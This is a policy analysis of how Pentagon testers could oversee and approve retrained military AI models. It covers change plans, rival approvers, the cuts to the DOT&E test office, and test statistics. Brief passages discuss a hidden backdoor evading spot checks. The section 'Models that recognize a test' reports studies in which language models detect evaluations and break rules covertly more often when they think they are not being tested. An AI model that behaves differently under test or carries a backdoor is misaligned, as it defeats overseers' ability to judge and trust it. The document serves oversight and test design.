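The testers need enough pictures to check a margin of two points. If they had only 100 pictures of trucks under snow, version 8.1 might correct three of version 7's mistakes and make three new ones, for the same score. By the usual statistical standard, that result could still be consistent with a real drop of about four points. With 400 pictures and the same proportion of changed answers, it could be consistent with a drop of about two.

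Testing every category separately, however, would fail many harmless versions. If a harmless version has a 5 percent chance of failing each of 12 independent categories through bad luck, 46 percent of harmless versions would fail at least one. The testers could reduce these failures by collecting more pictures or allowing a second test. But if the contractor can keep retesting without limit, a bad version will eventually pass, so the drone plan would need something like the FDA's restriction on retesting.

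Testing on hidden pictures also leaves out soldiers, whose use of the system is the reason for an operational test. Version 8.1 might label vehicles as accurately as before but draw its boxes half a second later, so that soldiers watching the video miss them. The FDA asks companies to consider whether users need to try a changed device before its release. The Army could require a day of flying for every fifth version, or whenever a computer detects a change in timing.

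Changes an enemy chooses are the hardest for a plan to cover. In the summer, the testers could foresee snow and collect pictures of it, but they might not foresee that the enemy would begin hiding launchers inside logging trucks. The brigade would then urgently need a model that treated some logging trucks as launchers, which the plan forbids. A change plan speeds up routine retraining, but in this kind of emergency the Army would still need a person to decide quickly.

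### Who decides that a change is inside the limits

Under the FDA's system, the company is the first to judge whether a change fits its plan. If it thinks the change fits, it records its reasoning and releases the change. A company that wants to avoid months of review has a reason to interpret the plan broadly. A drone contractor whose customer wants the update quickly would have a similar reason.

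A computer can check the drone model's scores and its list of labels, but it would have more trouble checking the definitions behind the labels. The contractor could tell the people who label its pictures to count any truck carrying long tubes as a launcher, and the model would still have the same three labels. The contractor could also update the camera's software to make the pictures sharper, and argue that the camera was the same.

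The testers could deter this with spot checks. Suppose the contractor releases 26 versions a year and the testers pick five at random, examine the training data and have soldiers fly with the model. If the contractor wrongly released four of the 26 under the plan, the testers have a 60 percent chance of examining at least one of them. That might make a careless contractor more careful, especially if a contractor that violated the plan would lose it and need a signature for every release.

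Spot checks protect less against someone who needs to get only one bad version fielded. The testers would have a 19 percent chance of picking that version, and it would already be on the drones when they examined it. This is a serious weakness for anyone worried mainly about secret control of weapons, because the automatic tests could miss a hidden backdoor.

Waiting for complaints instead would be risky. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, points out that the FDA's database of harmful events cannot capture a model's gradual decline, because that is not an event anyone has to report. Soldiers might report a strike on a truck, but probably not that a model finds slightly fewer launchers than it did in September.

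### Other possible approvers

A body other than the operational testers would need three things to approve each release: some independence from the people who want the model, enough expertise to judge it, and the power to refuse it. None of the four American candidates has all three today. The fifth body in the table is British and could serve as a template for a new American regulator.

| Body | Independence from developers | Expertise | Present power over releases |
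|---|---|---|---|
| Chief Digital and AI Office | Low, since it also delivers AI | AI policy and development | Sets policy, which the services carry out |
| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Outside the services, but responsible for speeding up AI | Technology and developmental testing | One of three officials who approve most autonomous weapons before formal development |
| Assessment team under the fiscal 2026 defense act | Depends on its leaders and staff | Meant to combine people from different offices | Develops standards and test procedures |
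| NIST's AI center | High, since it is outside the Pentagon | Testing AI models, with less experience of weapons | None |
| Military Aviation Authority | Separate from aircraft programs, but inside the defence ministry | Aircraft safety | Can withhold approval of British military aircraft |

The Chief Digital and AI Office has the most obvious claim to understand the models. But it has principal responsibility both for developing and deploying AI across the department and for overseeing its responsible use, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026. Even its Responsible AI Division combines these jobs. Officials told GAO that the division was supposed to build trust through rigorous testing and monitoring and to streamline "policy/regulatory barriers".

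The office reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025, when the deputy secretary placed it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The move was intended to "drive AI adoption", according to the memo quoted in Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the office, welcomed the move in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) because it had let the office become "much more focused on execution of capability". The change may help the office deliver models, but it makes the office poorly suited to rejecting them.

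It also has too few people for its existing oversight work. By February 2026 it had filled only three of its ten authorized responsible-AI positions, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), an article on GAO's findings. Bot Mutiny's summary of the same GAO report, *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), adds that officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during the office's restructuring. The council that coordinates responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter. GAO recommended that the office fix both problems, and the Pentagon agreed.

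The military services carry out most of the responsible-AI work themselves, so these vacancies don't measure how well the Pentagon tests models. But GAO found that the department had 378 AI use cases in February. Three people could not plausibly examine new versions of more than a few of them. Congress could add staff, but the office would still have a mission to deliver AI quickly.

The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, a senior civilian outside the Army, is better placed to refuse a service's request. The Coons-Reed bill would make this official responsible for approving autonomous weapons before they are fielded. People who dislike a tester's veto might prefer this choice because the under secretary is accountable for late weapons as well as bad ones.

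The objection to having Congress make the under secretary the second approver is that the same official would then be responsible for both refusing weak models and removing obstacles to releasing them. The under secretary now oversees the chief AI office, which has a 30-day target for new models. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a study of how the services buy AI, explains that the under secretary also oversees the monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements that are not in law.

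The assessment team is newer. The fiscal 2026 defense authorization act required the Secretary of Defense to set it up by June 2026 and have it develop a framework for assessing AI models across the department. The framework must cover performance standards, test procedures, security and ethical principles. According to Courtney, the team writes the rules for assessment, and nothing in those rules suggests that a service needs the team's permission to release a model.

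The team could still help whoever becomes the approver by setting common standards of evidence. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, found that each service's test authority sets its own, including how many samples testers need and which attacks they must try. If the Air Force has approved a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines, the Navy does not even have to look at the Air Force's evidence before using the model on ships' turbines. Common standards would let one tester use another's work and make it harder for a program manager to seek out the most lenient tester.

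The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is further removed from the military because it belongs to the Commerce Department. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates companies' models, largely through voluntary agreements. In July 2026 NIST also announced an AI Technology Evaluation that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The data would serve the same purpose as the drone testers' hidden pictures.

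NIST has no brigade to fly drones, though, and it would need classified pictures of enemy launchers to test the model. It also cannot give the Army orders. It might do better advising on test methods, or holding some hidden data, while an Army test agency handles the soldiers and the drones.

### A presidential memorandum on assurance

President Trump could have named an approver in June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons. The memorandum makes "assurance" one of four pillars of national security AI, meaning that AI systems must be reliable, controllable and lawful. But Kane and Chaudhry complain that it identifies no office responsible for assurance and directs no funding to it.

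The text largely supports them. It assigns the duty of assurance to the "national security enterprise", which covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and every other agency with a national security role. When so many organizations share a duty, each can assume that another is checking version 8.

The memorandum does require particular officials to write methods for testing AI, which qualifies the criticism. It gave the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days, ending on October 3, to develop a joint strategy for managing AI risk. Within the same period, the secretary, working through the National Security Agency, and the intelligence director also had to submit standard testing methods. But nobody has the job of applying those methods to a given model and deciding whether it may go into use.

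Another passage comes closer to requiring a second approver. Agencies must ensure that no company can "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" an AI system on which troops depend. The drone contractor therefore could not send version 8 straight to the brigade if the change was material. But the program manager is part of the federal government, so the program manager's approval alone would apparently satisfy the rule.

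### Britain's Military Aviation Authority

Since 2010, Britain has had a regulator with the power to refuse military aircraft. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that escaping fuel had most likely met a hot pipe. Design decisions made over about 20 years had combined to create the danger. Someone who assesses each retraining of a model separately could miss a danger that builds up the same way.

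Haddon-Cave also found serious errors in the document meant to show that the Nimrod was safe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written it for the ministry's own project team, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. He concluded that QinetiQ had failed to do that job properly. A milder reform of AI testing might provide a similar separate adviser, but the Nimrod's adviser did not prevent a bad safety assessment.

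The Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority the following April. The authority writes the rules for military air safety, certifies aircraft designs and inspects the organizations that design and maintain aircraft. It can withhold or withdraw its approval. The service that flies an aircraft still has to release it for use, so the authority cannot force a service to fly an aircraft it does not want. This arrangement resembles the second approver in the drone case.

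British rules broadly require the regulator's approval only for major design changes, not minor ones. In this respect the system resembles an FDA change plan backed by a veto, and it has the same risk that someone will classify a major change as minor.

The authority's independence is limited. It sits inside the Ministry of Defence, though outside the teams that buy and operate aircraft. Its powers come from the defence secretary, not an act of Parliament, so a minister could presumably weaken it more easily than Congress could repeal a statute. Its expertise is also limited to air safety. It would check whether version 8 could make a drone crash, but judging whether the model can tell a truck from a launcher is a different task.

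Britain has a separate directive on dependable AI in defence, Joint Service Publication 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It requires defence organizations to manage the risks of AI throughout a system's life and to appoint senior officers responsible for doing so. Safety regulators keep their powers over the equipment they already regulate. The directive does not create an equivalent of the Military Aviation Authority for AI, so responsibility for a retrained target-recognition model stays mainly with the organization that wants to use it.

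## How independent the testers are in practice

By law, the Director and the test office are independent of everyone in the Pentagon who buys weapons. But in May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered most of the office's civilian staff out with a two-page memorandum, without any change to that law. Opponents of a tester's veto can argue that Congress would be giving it to an office that a Secretary can empty within weeks. Supporters can answer that staff cuts would also undermine the main alternative, in which testers only report, because the office would still need people to watch the tests and write the reports.

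### The May 2025 memorandum

Pete Hegseth signed the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) on May 27. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and "non-statutory" functions in the office, and that these affected how quickly the military could get the best systems to its troops. His orders took effect at once:

- The office would keep 30 civilians, at most one of them from the Senior Executive Service (the top tier of career officials), and 15 military staff.
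- Every other civilian would get a layoff notice within seven days, and all the senior executives would go on leave immediately.
- Contractors would stop supplying staff within seven days. After 60 days the office could ask for some back, subject to the deputy secretary's review.
- Civilians whom the services had lent to the office would return to those services, which could choose whether to keep their jobs.
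- Carroll Quade, the Navy department's deputy for test and evaluation, would run the office for the time being.

Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year but did not show how. Cutting 96 civilian posts at an assumed $250,000 each would save $24 million. Air & Space Forces Magazine put the number of contract staff at between 100 and 200, and cutting 200 of them at an assumed $500,000 each would save another $100 million. So the figure seems to assume cuts to other work that the office pays for. More than a year later, in August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross were still asking who had produced the estimate. Their letter, which Warren's office released, also says that Quade had acknowledged a role in the internal review for the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team.

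There is a reasonable case for a smaller office, since one that mostly reviews other people's tests does not obviously need more than 100 civilians and as many contractors. The Pentagon said the cuts would return the office to its intended role as an oversight body and show the services and combatant commands "greater trust". Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary who called the office an honest broker, thought that its scope had grown and that "scaling it back might make some sense". Greg Zacharias, the office's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, acknowledged that it performed many "unstated functions", such as introducing the services to new testing technology, though he thought the services lacked the people to do this themselves.

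But Hegseth ended the contracts first and then gave the office 60 days to identify which ones it needed for the work the law requires, and that order counts against the Pentagon.

Some critics suspect that the cuts were meant to hide failures. "No testers, no failures," Zacharias told Air & Space Forces Magazine, suggesting that the administration wanted to field the Golden Dome missile shield without awkward results. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, called it "suspicious" that the cuts came before a request for far more military spending, in Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Neither offered direct evidence of an intent to hide failures. For the question of whether testers should have a veto, Hegseth's motive matters less than how easily he made the cuts, because a Secretary who did want to hide failures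 could use the same kind of memorandum.

### What GAO found a year later

A Senate report on the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act called for a review of the reorganization, which GAO conducted between January and June 2026. Its auditors compared staffing data from before and after the memorandum. They interviewed officials from the test office, the deputy secretary's office and the Pentagon's personnel service, and read documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses, the nonprofit research center that supplied much of the test office's analysis. GAO published its report, GAO-26-108859, on June 30.

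Much of GAO's account of the effects comes from "action officers", the staff who each follow a set of weapons programs. They know the work best, but they had lost colleagues and taken on extra programs, so they had some reason to stress the harm. The staffing figures do not depend on their opinions.

| Authorized civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
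| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber Assessment Program | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

The land warfare group, which seems the likeliest to follow an Army drone, had five posts in January where it once had 19.

Warren and Norcross cite the same GAO review but give a different starting figure, reporting a fall from 126 posts to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) also gives 126 and adds that 106 of those posts were filled at the time. The two starting figures differ by 37, probably because GAO arranged its table by the office's new structure. The table lists 14 posts in May 2025 for a space and strategic warfare area that the office created only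 later. It has no row for a directorate that, according to Scanlon, handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies until the reorganization abolished it. Posts in units with no successor could account for the difference, but this is an inference.

The cut was therefore 66 percent by one count and 76 percent by the other. Neither count includes military staff. The office had 45 civilian posts in January 2026, having regained 15 beyond the 30 that Hegseth had allowed. His ceiling also totaled 45, but that included 15 military staff. The office had also issued six separate layoff notices between June and October 2025, before a stopgap funding law paused layoffs across the government in November.

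The Pentagon lost about 10 percent of its civilian employees in 2025, more than 78,000 people, according to GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026). The law requires the department to analyze the likely effects before it makes such reductions, and GAO found that it had not done so consistently. The department-wide cuts do not explain why the test office lost at least two-thirds of its posts.

The office's deputy directors used to belong to the Senior Executive Service, with a standing close to a two-star general's. They also provided continuity when an administration or a Director changed. The reorganization abolished these posts and gave the deputies' duties to action officers one tier lower, who kept their existing work and supervised nobody. The Director told GAO of plans to make the new deputies supervisors, still at the lower grade. In passages that Warren and Norcross quote, GAO found that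 the old rank had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programs and had helped persuade the services that the office mattered. A general who wants a retrained model fielded this week will find it easier to dismiss a mid-level official's objections.

**Test data.** The Institute for Defense Analyses also managed the Pentagon's raw test data. When its contract work stopped, the action officers lost access to that data for about two months, just as they were taking over the programs of colleagues who had left. The Director still had a legal right to see the data, but that right was of little use while the people who managed the data had stopped work. The office also lost some of its secure rooms, which made it harder to oversee classified programs.

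GAO counted between 237 and 266 programs on the Director's oversight list in fiscal years 2021 to 2024. The count fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Breaking Defense also gives 173, but for May 2025, before the removals, which does not fit GAO's yearly totals. POGO reports a drop from 251 to 152, perhaps because it compared lists from different dates.

Some programs left the list because they had finished testing, merged with others or ended, and others left because the office decided it no longer needed to oversee them. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* names the Army's new squad weapons among the programs that lost operational-test oversight. These weapons include the first wholly new standard rifle since the troubled M16 family. The Army's testers can still examine the rifle, but the Director no longer approves their plan.

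It is unclear how much the staff shortage contributed to these removals. Warren and Norcross asked about this and whether the services or defense companies influenced which programs were removed. If a service could get its own program taken off the list, the office would lack independence even with a full staff.

**Rapid-prototyping programs.** In fiscal 2024, Congress gave the office $10.6 million to oversee more programs on the middle-tier route. By early 2026, the office still covered only about one in seven middle-tier programs. Action officers told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests that the law would otherwise require. GAO relayed the concern but did not report that any service had done this. A cheap drone with a frequently retrained model might take this route.

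GAO made no formal recommendations, but in its cover letter it suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of middle-tier and classified programs, whether the Director has enough authority over staffing and senior posts, and whether the Pentagon needs its own store of test data. GAO warned of the risk of undocumented shortfalls but did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with one. The reorganization was only a year old, and it is hard for auditors to find shortfalls that nobody recorded.

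### What Congress has protected

Congress responded in December 2025 with section 904 of the fiscal 2026 authorization act, which requires the Secretary to request enough money for the Director's duties. It also lets the Director hire federally funded research centers to plan tests, analyze data and draft reports, and requires the Secretary to provide the funds. Formally, this reverses much of the order that ended contractor support.

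The section also protects seven of the office's programs until September 30, 2027, including its cyber assessments, its work on countermeasures and a program on how aircraft survive attack. The Secretary may not close, merge, move or weaken any of the seven, according to the text that Counsel Stack reproduces. The Secretary can waive this protection without the defense committees' agreement, but must act through the Director, send the committees a plan and wait 30 days.

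None of this sets a minimum number of staff. Of the action officers who would have to read the results for version 8, only those in the cyber program are protected by name. The budget rule depends on what counts as "sufficient", which the Secretary judges first. The two-thirds cut in the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request is hard to reconcile with section 904 unless a far smaller office can do everything the law requires, and the action officers' accounts suggest that it cannot.

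Congress can provide more than the Pentagon requests, and it has begun to address the missing senior posts. Section 212 of the committee's June version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would give the Director a "sufficient number" of deputies and require them all to come from the Senior Executive Service.

Section 219 of the 2025 act also names three programs that the Director must assess in the annual report, including the command network for defending the United States against missiles. The Pentagon cannot avoid these assessments by revising the oversight list. Congress could impose the same requirement for an important AI targeting system, though it could hardly legislate for every drone.

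In a statement accompanying the 2026 appropriations act, Congress told the test office to explain within 60 days how the reorganization had affected its work. Scanlon reports that the office had not sent that explanation as of May 2026.

### The missing annual reports

Amy Henninger became Director almost ten months after the memorandum, so she inherited the cuts. But she apparently ordered the removal of the office's reports from the public internet, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story.

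The links disappeared on July 30, and readers now need a Common Access Card, which the Pentagon issues to military personnel, civilian employees and some contractors. According to Defense News, a Pentagon official said the reason was that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities. The worry is fair, because software might find a pattern in 25 years of paragraphs about a radar's faults even if any one of them may reveal little.

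But the old reports had been public for years, and any competent intelligence service will have copies. On August 17 POGO could still open many of the files at their former addresses, and it has posted its own archive. Removing the old reports therefore inconveniences journalists and congressional staff more than it does foreign governments. The security argument is stronger for reports the office has not yet written.

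Besides the rule that Congress must get an unclassified version, a statute that POGO cites requires the Pentagon to post the reports it owes Congress on a public website. Warren and Norcross demanded that Hegseth restore the collection and answer their questions by August 26. There is no sign that the office had done so by early December.

Outsiders cannot tell whether Henninger made an independent judgment about security or gave way to pressure. Either way, the removal reduces the publicity that testers without a veto depend on.

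DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report*, which covers the year of the layoffs, still criticized the adequacy of several tests and recorded that the Director had rejected a test plan. The remaining staff were evidently willing to object, at least in the programs they still had time to follow.

### Testers inside the services

If the Director's office shrinks, the service test agencies matter more. The Pentagon's defense of the cuts depends on trusting the services, and the Army Test and Evaluation Command (ATEC) would test the Army's drone with or without the Director's oversight.

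These agencies have real independence from the people who build a system. Their commanders do not work for the program manager or the contractor, and traditionally report to the head of the service. An Army Chief of Staff has good reason to want honest results, because the Army's soldiers will depend on the drone.

The brigade that wants version 8 and the testers who doubt it both ultimately answer to the Army Chief of Staff, who may also have told Congress that the drone will be ready by spring. The officer who commands the test agency usually hopes for another post in the same service. This doesn't prove that service testers soften their findings, but they would need some courage to block a model that their chief had promised.

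The law does little to help the heads of the service test agencies. Section 139 requires the President to explain the Director's removal to Congress and to show the Director's budget separately, but it gives the agency heads no such protection. Their main duty under it comes indirectly, from the requirement that their service promptly report its operational test results to the Director.

Service testers told GAO in the 1990s that they relied partly on the Director's backing when they took unpopular positions. In 2025, William LaPlante, the former acquisition chief, doubted that the Air Force's test center had "the clout" on its own to get faults fixed. So the cuts at the Director's office probably weakened the service testers too, even where they kept all their own staff.

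It is unclear whether the services kept their testing staff. Warren and Norcross asked how the Pentagon was allowing for "the military services reducing their test and evaluation capabilities". They assumed such cuts but gave no figures. The services' test agencies employ many civilians, so the department-wide reductions of 2025 may well have affected them. The agencies may also have gained a few experienced people when Hegseth sent the services' employees back from the test office.

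A service agency is probably independent enough to help catch honest mistakes, because the Army also suffers when its drones strike logging trucks. It is a much weaker safeguard against misuse from above. If the Army's leaders wanted version 9 to ignore certain vehicles, they could give orders to the testers whose approval it would need.

### What real independence would look like

Money and staff are the easiest part of the testers' independence to protect by law. Congress could extend section 904's protection from seven programs to the whole office, with a minimum number of action officers and a waiting period before any large layoff. Under such a rule, Hegseth would have had to send the committees his plan in May 2025 and hear their objections before laying off staff. Requiring the committees' consent would be a stronger protection, though a President might challenge it in court.

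A fixed term would help the Director less than it seems to. A term of six years, say, would outlast any single presidential term, but the memorandum weakened the office by removing the staff and putting in charge an official from one of the services whose weapons the office judges. A fixed term would need a rule that a senior career deputy takes over when the Director's post is vacant, and the office would first need to have such deputies again. The commander of a service test agency would also need a fixed tour, and some assurance that the leaders whose weapons had failed would not decide the commander's next promotion.

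The most convincing evidence of independence would be a series of adverse findings for which the testers were not punished. The next annual report, due by January 31, 2027, will be the first to cover a period in which Henninger was Director. It will show whether the public can still read the office's findings, and the following year's budget will show whether the office lost funding after reporting them. For a retrained model, a smaller sign would be a tester who put an objection to version 8 on record before its release and still had the same job when version 10 arrived.

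## Whether testers can judge a retrained model

Testers who are free to object to version 8 of the drone's model still need to work out whether they should. Arithmetic limits how well any tester can do this, however skilled. Testers also need enough people, data and tools, and the Pentagon is fairly frank in its own documents about what its testers lack.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the model mistakes a fraction *p* of logging trucks for missile launchers, and soldiers show it *n* different trucks. The chance that it gets every truck right is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Testers who want 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below *p* need enough trucks to reduce that chance to 5 percent. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the highest failure rate that testers can't rule out after *n* trials without a failure at about 3/*n*.

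To show that the rate is below 1 percent, the testers need 299 trucks without a mistake, or 473 if they allow one mistake. To show that it is below 0.1 percent, they need 2,995 without a mistake.

A false-alarm rate of one percent is not a demanding standard. If a platoon sees 60 logging trucks a day, the model would mistake one for a launcher about every other day at that rate, compared with about every 17 days at 0.1 percent.

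The pictures also have to show different trucks. If 300 pictures are 30 frames each of ten trucks, and the model nearly always gives the same answer for the same truck, the testers have run closer to ten trials than 300. Ten trials without a false alarm are still consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 26 percent. A clean result in snow is also little evidence of how the model will perform in fog, so covering six kinds of weather and terrain to the 1 percent standard would take 1,794 trucks.

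A computer can run that many recorded pictures in minutes, but live testing is far slower. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2024), a group of university researchers working for the Director's office, looked at the facilities that test electronic-warfare equipment against simulated radar signals. Most tests there last a few weeks, cost a great deal and produce "just a couple thousand runs". Even if every run succeeded, that would be too few to show a failure rate below 0.1 percent. The facilities are also booked all year, which leaves little room for another test when a system changes.

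The Army could hope to check version 8 on thousands of pictures, but it could have soldiers use the model on only a small fraction of that number.

### Comparing two versions picture by picture

A retrained model can make many new errors even if its average accuracy is unchanged. For example, version 7 might label 950 of 1,000 pictures correctly. If version 8 corrects all 50 of those errors but mislabels 50 other pictures, it will also score 950.

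Testers can address this with a paired comparison, in which they run both versions on the same pictures and count fixes and regressions separately for each kind of vehicle and setting. If retraining made no real difference to trucks under snow, fixes and regressions should be about equally common there. Suppose version 7 gets two of 400 pictures of such trucks wrong, and version 8 gets those two right but 20 others wrong. Of the 22 changed answers, 20 are regressions. Luck alone would produce a split at least that bad about once in 16,500 tries.

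Paired comparison also saves labor. The two versions disagree on every picture that shows a regression, so testers can run both on 100,000 unlabeled pictures from the brigade's flights and have people examine only the disagreements. If the versions disagree on 2 percent, people examine 2,000 pictures.

The method can't find mistakes that both versions make, so if the original operational test missed a mistake and version 8 repeats it, the method will miss it too. It also replays flights that soldiers flew while looking at version 7's labels, and they might have flown somewhere else if they had seen version 8's.

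Somebody also has to decide how bad each mistake is. Ordinary scoring counts every wrong label equally, so calling a tank a truck lowers the score as much as calling a logging truck a missile launcher. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center describes scoring methods that give partial credit for near misses. When its researchers tried them on invented models, the ranking depended heavily on the weights. Some weights favored a cautious model, which might output only "vehicle" when its confidence is low, and others favored a bolder one that outputs "missile launcher". The right weights depend on the consequences of each error in combat, which soldiers and operational testers probably know better than the people who trained the model.

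### How test pictures wear out

Giving the contractor only overall scores keeps the hidden pictures useful for longer, but they still become less reliable with repeated use. Suppose the contractor trains 20 candidate versions, each 95 percent accurate in real use, and the testers report every candidate's overall score on 1,000 hidden pictures. If the candidates' mistakes are unrelated, their scores will vary by chance, and the best will be about 96.3 percent. The contractor submits that one, and the testers see a 1.3-point improvement even though it is no more accurate in real use than the others.

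In an extreme demonstration, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues generated data with random labels, so that no model could be right more than half the time (*The Reusable Holdout*, 2015). They then let an imaginary analyst use the held-out test data to help choose which variables the model would rely on. On that same test data, the finished model appeared to be right about 63 percent of the time.

Their remedy is a program that controls the developer's access to the hidden data. If a model does about as well on the hidden data as on its training data, the program returns only the training score, which reveals almost nothing new. If the scores differ, the program reports the hidden score with a little random noise added, and this uses up one of a limited number of such answers. This makes a dataset last much longer. But in the drone's case, the noise could hide a small regression on trucks under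 snow.

Reusing a test set may be less of a problem in practice than in theory. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had used for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new pictures, but the models that had done best on the old set generally still did best. The researchers attributed the drop more to slightly harder pictures than to overuse of the old set. That should worry the Army too, because small differences in how people chose the pictures lowered accuracy by more than ten points.

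Replacing the pictures regularly also helps, but it takes work. If a new model is released every two weeks and the testers replace 100 of their 400 pictures of snowy trucks each time, they need 2,600 new pictures a year for one kind of vehicle in one setting.

Even with fresh pictures, repeated testing gives substandard models more chances to pass. Suppose a substandard version has a 5 percent chance of passing. If the contractor submits twelve substandard versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or 46 percent. If only three of the twelve are substandard, the chance is 14 percent. A veto could make this worse, since a contractor whose version fails has a strong incentive to make a small change and try again. To limit the chance that any of twelve substandard versions passes to 5 percent, the testers would need 543 clean trucks for each version instead of 299.

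### Models that recognize a test

This arithmetic holds only if a model behaves the same way in a test as in use, which is doubtful for language models. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have correctly identified the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people.

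Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, looked for covert rule-breaking in OpenAI models. When the researchers altered how far a model's written reasoning treated the situation as a test, the model broke rules less often if it took the situation for a test and more often if it did not. Vendors have since replaced the models in both studies, and more capable models probably recognize tests at least as easily.

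The worry that a model might detect a test and behave differently applies to the language models that help plan strikes, but not to the drone's model, which only labels vehicles. Operational testers have one advantage over laboratory testers here, because their job is to make tests resemble real operations. But a language model could still detect an exercise from its invented unit names or from a scenario that appears in no news report.

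### What the testers know about machine learning

In 2023 an official in the Director's office told the National Academies committee on Air Force AI that the department was "not where we need to be" even on machine learning. The official said that the office's established test designs were not enough for AI and that it had no equally proven designs to replace them. A speaker at one of the committee's sessions said of AI testing that "we are not classically trained to do this". The committee concluded that the Director's office lacked "the resources or the expertise" to carry out its plans across the department.

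The same office recommended that the military not field any substantive update to an AI system that can kill until it had tested the update operationally, and the committee agreed. The test could be small, depending on how much the developers had changed, and people who had tested the original should take part. This is close to official support for testing version 8 before release, though neither the office nor the committee said testers should have to approve it.

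That October, the office's chief AI officer warned that the services might field AI before testers could define an adequate test. Alexander (2023), in *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, made developing that definition a research priority.

Academic research offered limited help. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (Freeman and Kerr, 2023) reported on a survey of more than 200 papers. The papers dealt mostly with what the Pentagon would call developmental testing. A year later, the Acquisition Innovation Research Center still called ways of measuring a machine-learning test's adequacy "underexplored".

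The Pentagon has since issued its manual and guidebook on testing AI, so testers now have written methods for at least some models. It has also lost people who were developing those methods. The 2025 reorganization abolished the directorate that sponsored both research reports, and GAO found that the remaining staff lacked the expertise to oversee some programs.

DOT&E's own *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its annual report from March 2026, says that testers need skills in software integration and data analytics to measure the risks of AI systems. It also announces a study of the department's testing workforce to find out where expertise is missing after the recent cuts. The department can't yet show that its testers are ready to approve models, because it still has to find out where their expertise falls short.

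There is much less evidence about the service test agencies, which would do most of the testing. DoD Cyber Exchange's *AI Test & Evaluation Specialist*, a Pentagon job description, lists the right skills, including knowledge of machine-learning theory and the ability to judge how well a model will perform on new data. None of the four agencies appears to publish how many people it employs with those skills.

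The Army's test command has some staff who are comfortable with AI. Bader (2026), in *Solving The Wrong Problem*, describes how a team of the command's evaluators won an internal contest in 2025 with a tool that drafts evaluation plans. The tool worked well, but Bader came to think that the command should redesign the whole process instead of speeding up one step. Writing a test plan with AI takes different skills from finding a fault in a targeting model, so the win is weak evidence that the command could judge version 8.

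Testers also need realistic targets for the drone. DOT&E wants test ranges to have enough movable replicas of enemy air-defense vehicles, with realistic coatings, camouflage and decoys. For autonomous systems, it wants a credible simulated range, but it warns that rival militaries are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can build validated simulations of them. An Army tester might have an excellent method for comparing two models but no realistic camouflaged launcher to test them on.

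The most encouraging evidence on tools comes from Project Maven. According to the National Academies, one company built a tool that compared vendors' models on withheld test data and cut evaluation from months to hours. But the tool measured only each model's accuracy in isolation. The Academies' committee found that such tools did not yet evaluate the whole system or the effect of adding a model to it.

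### Models that testers can't open

The Army can include a right to the training data and parameters in the drone contract, but a company that sells the same language model to millions of customers has much less reason to agree to such a term.

Testers can do a good deal without access to a model's internals. They can give the old and new versions the same tasks and compare the answers, if the vendor lets them keep the old version. They can install a copy on a government network and record a digital fingerprint of the file, which would reveal any later change. If the model runs on the vendor's computers instead, the vendor could replace it after the test. Testers can also write new tasks and keep them within the government, which is necessary because they cannot check whether the vendor trained its model on published test questions.

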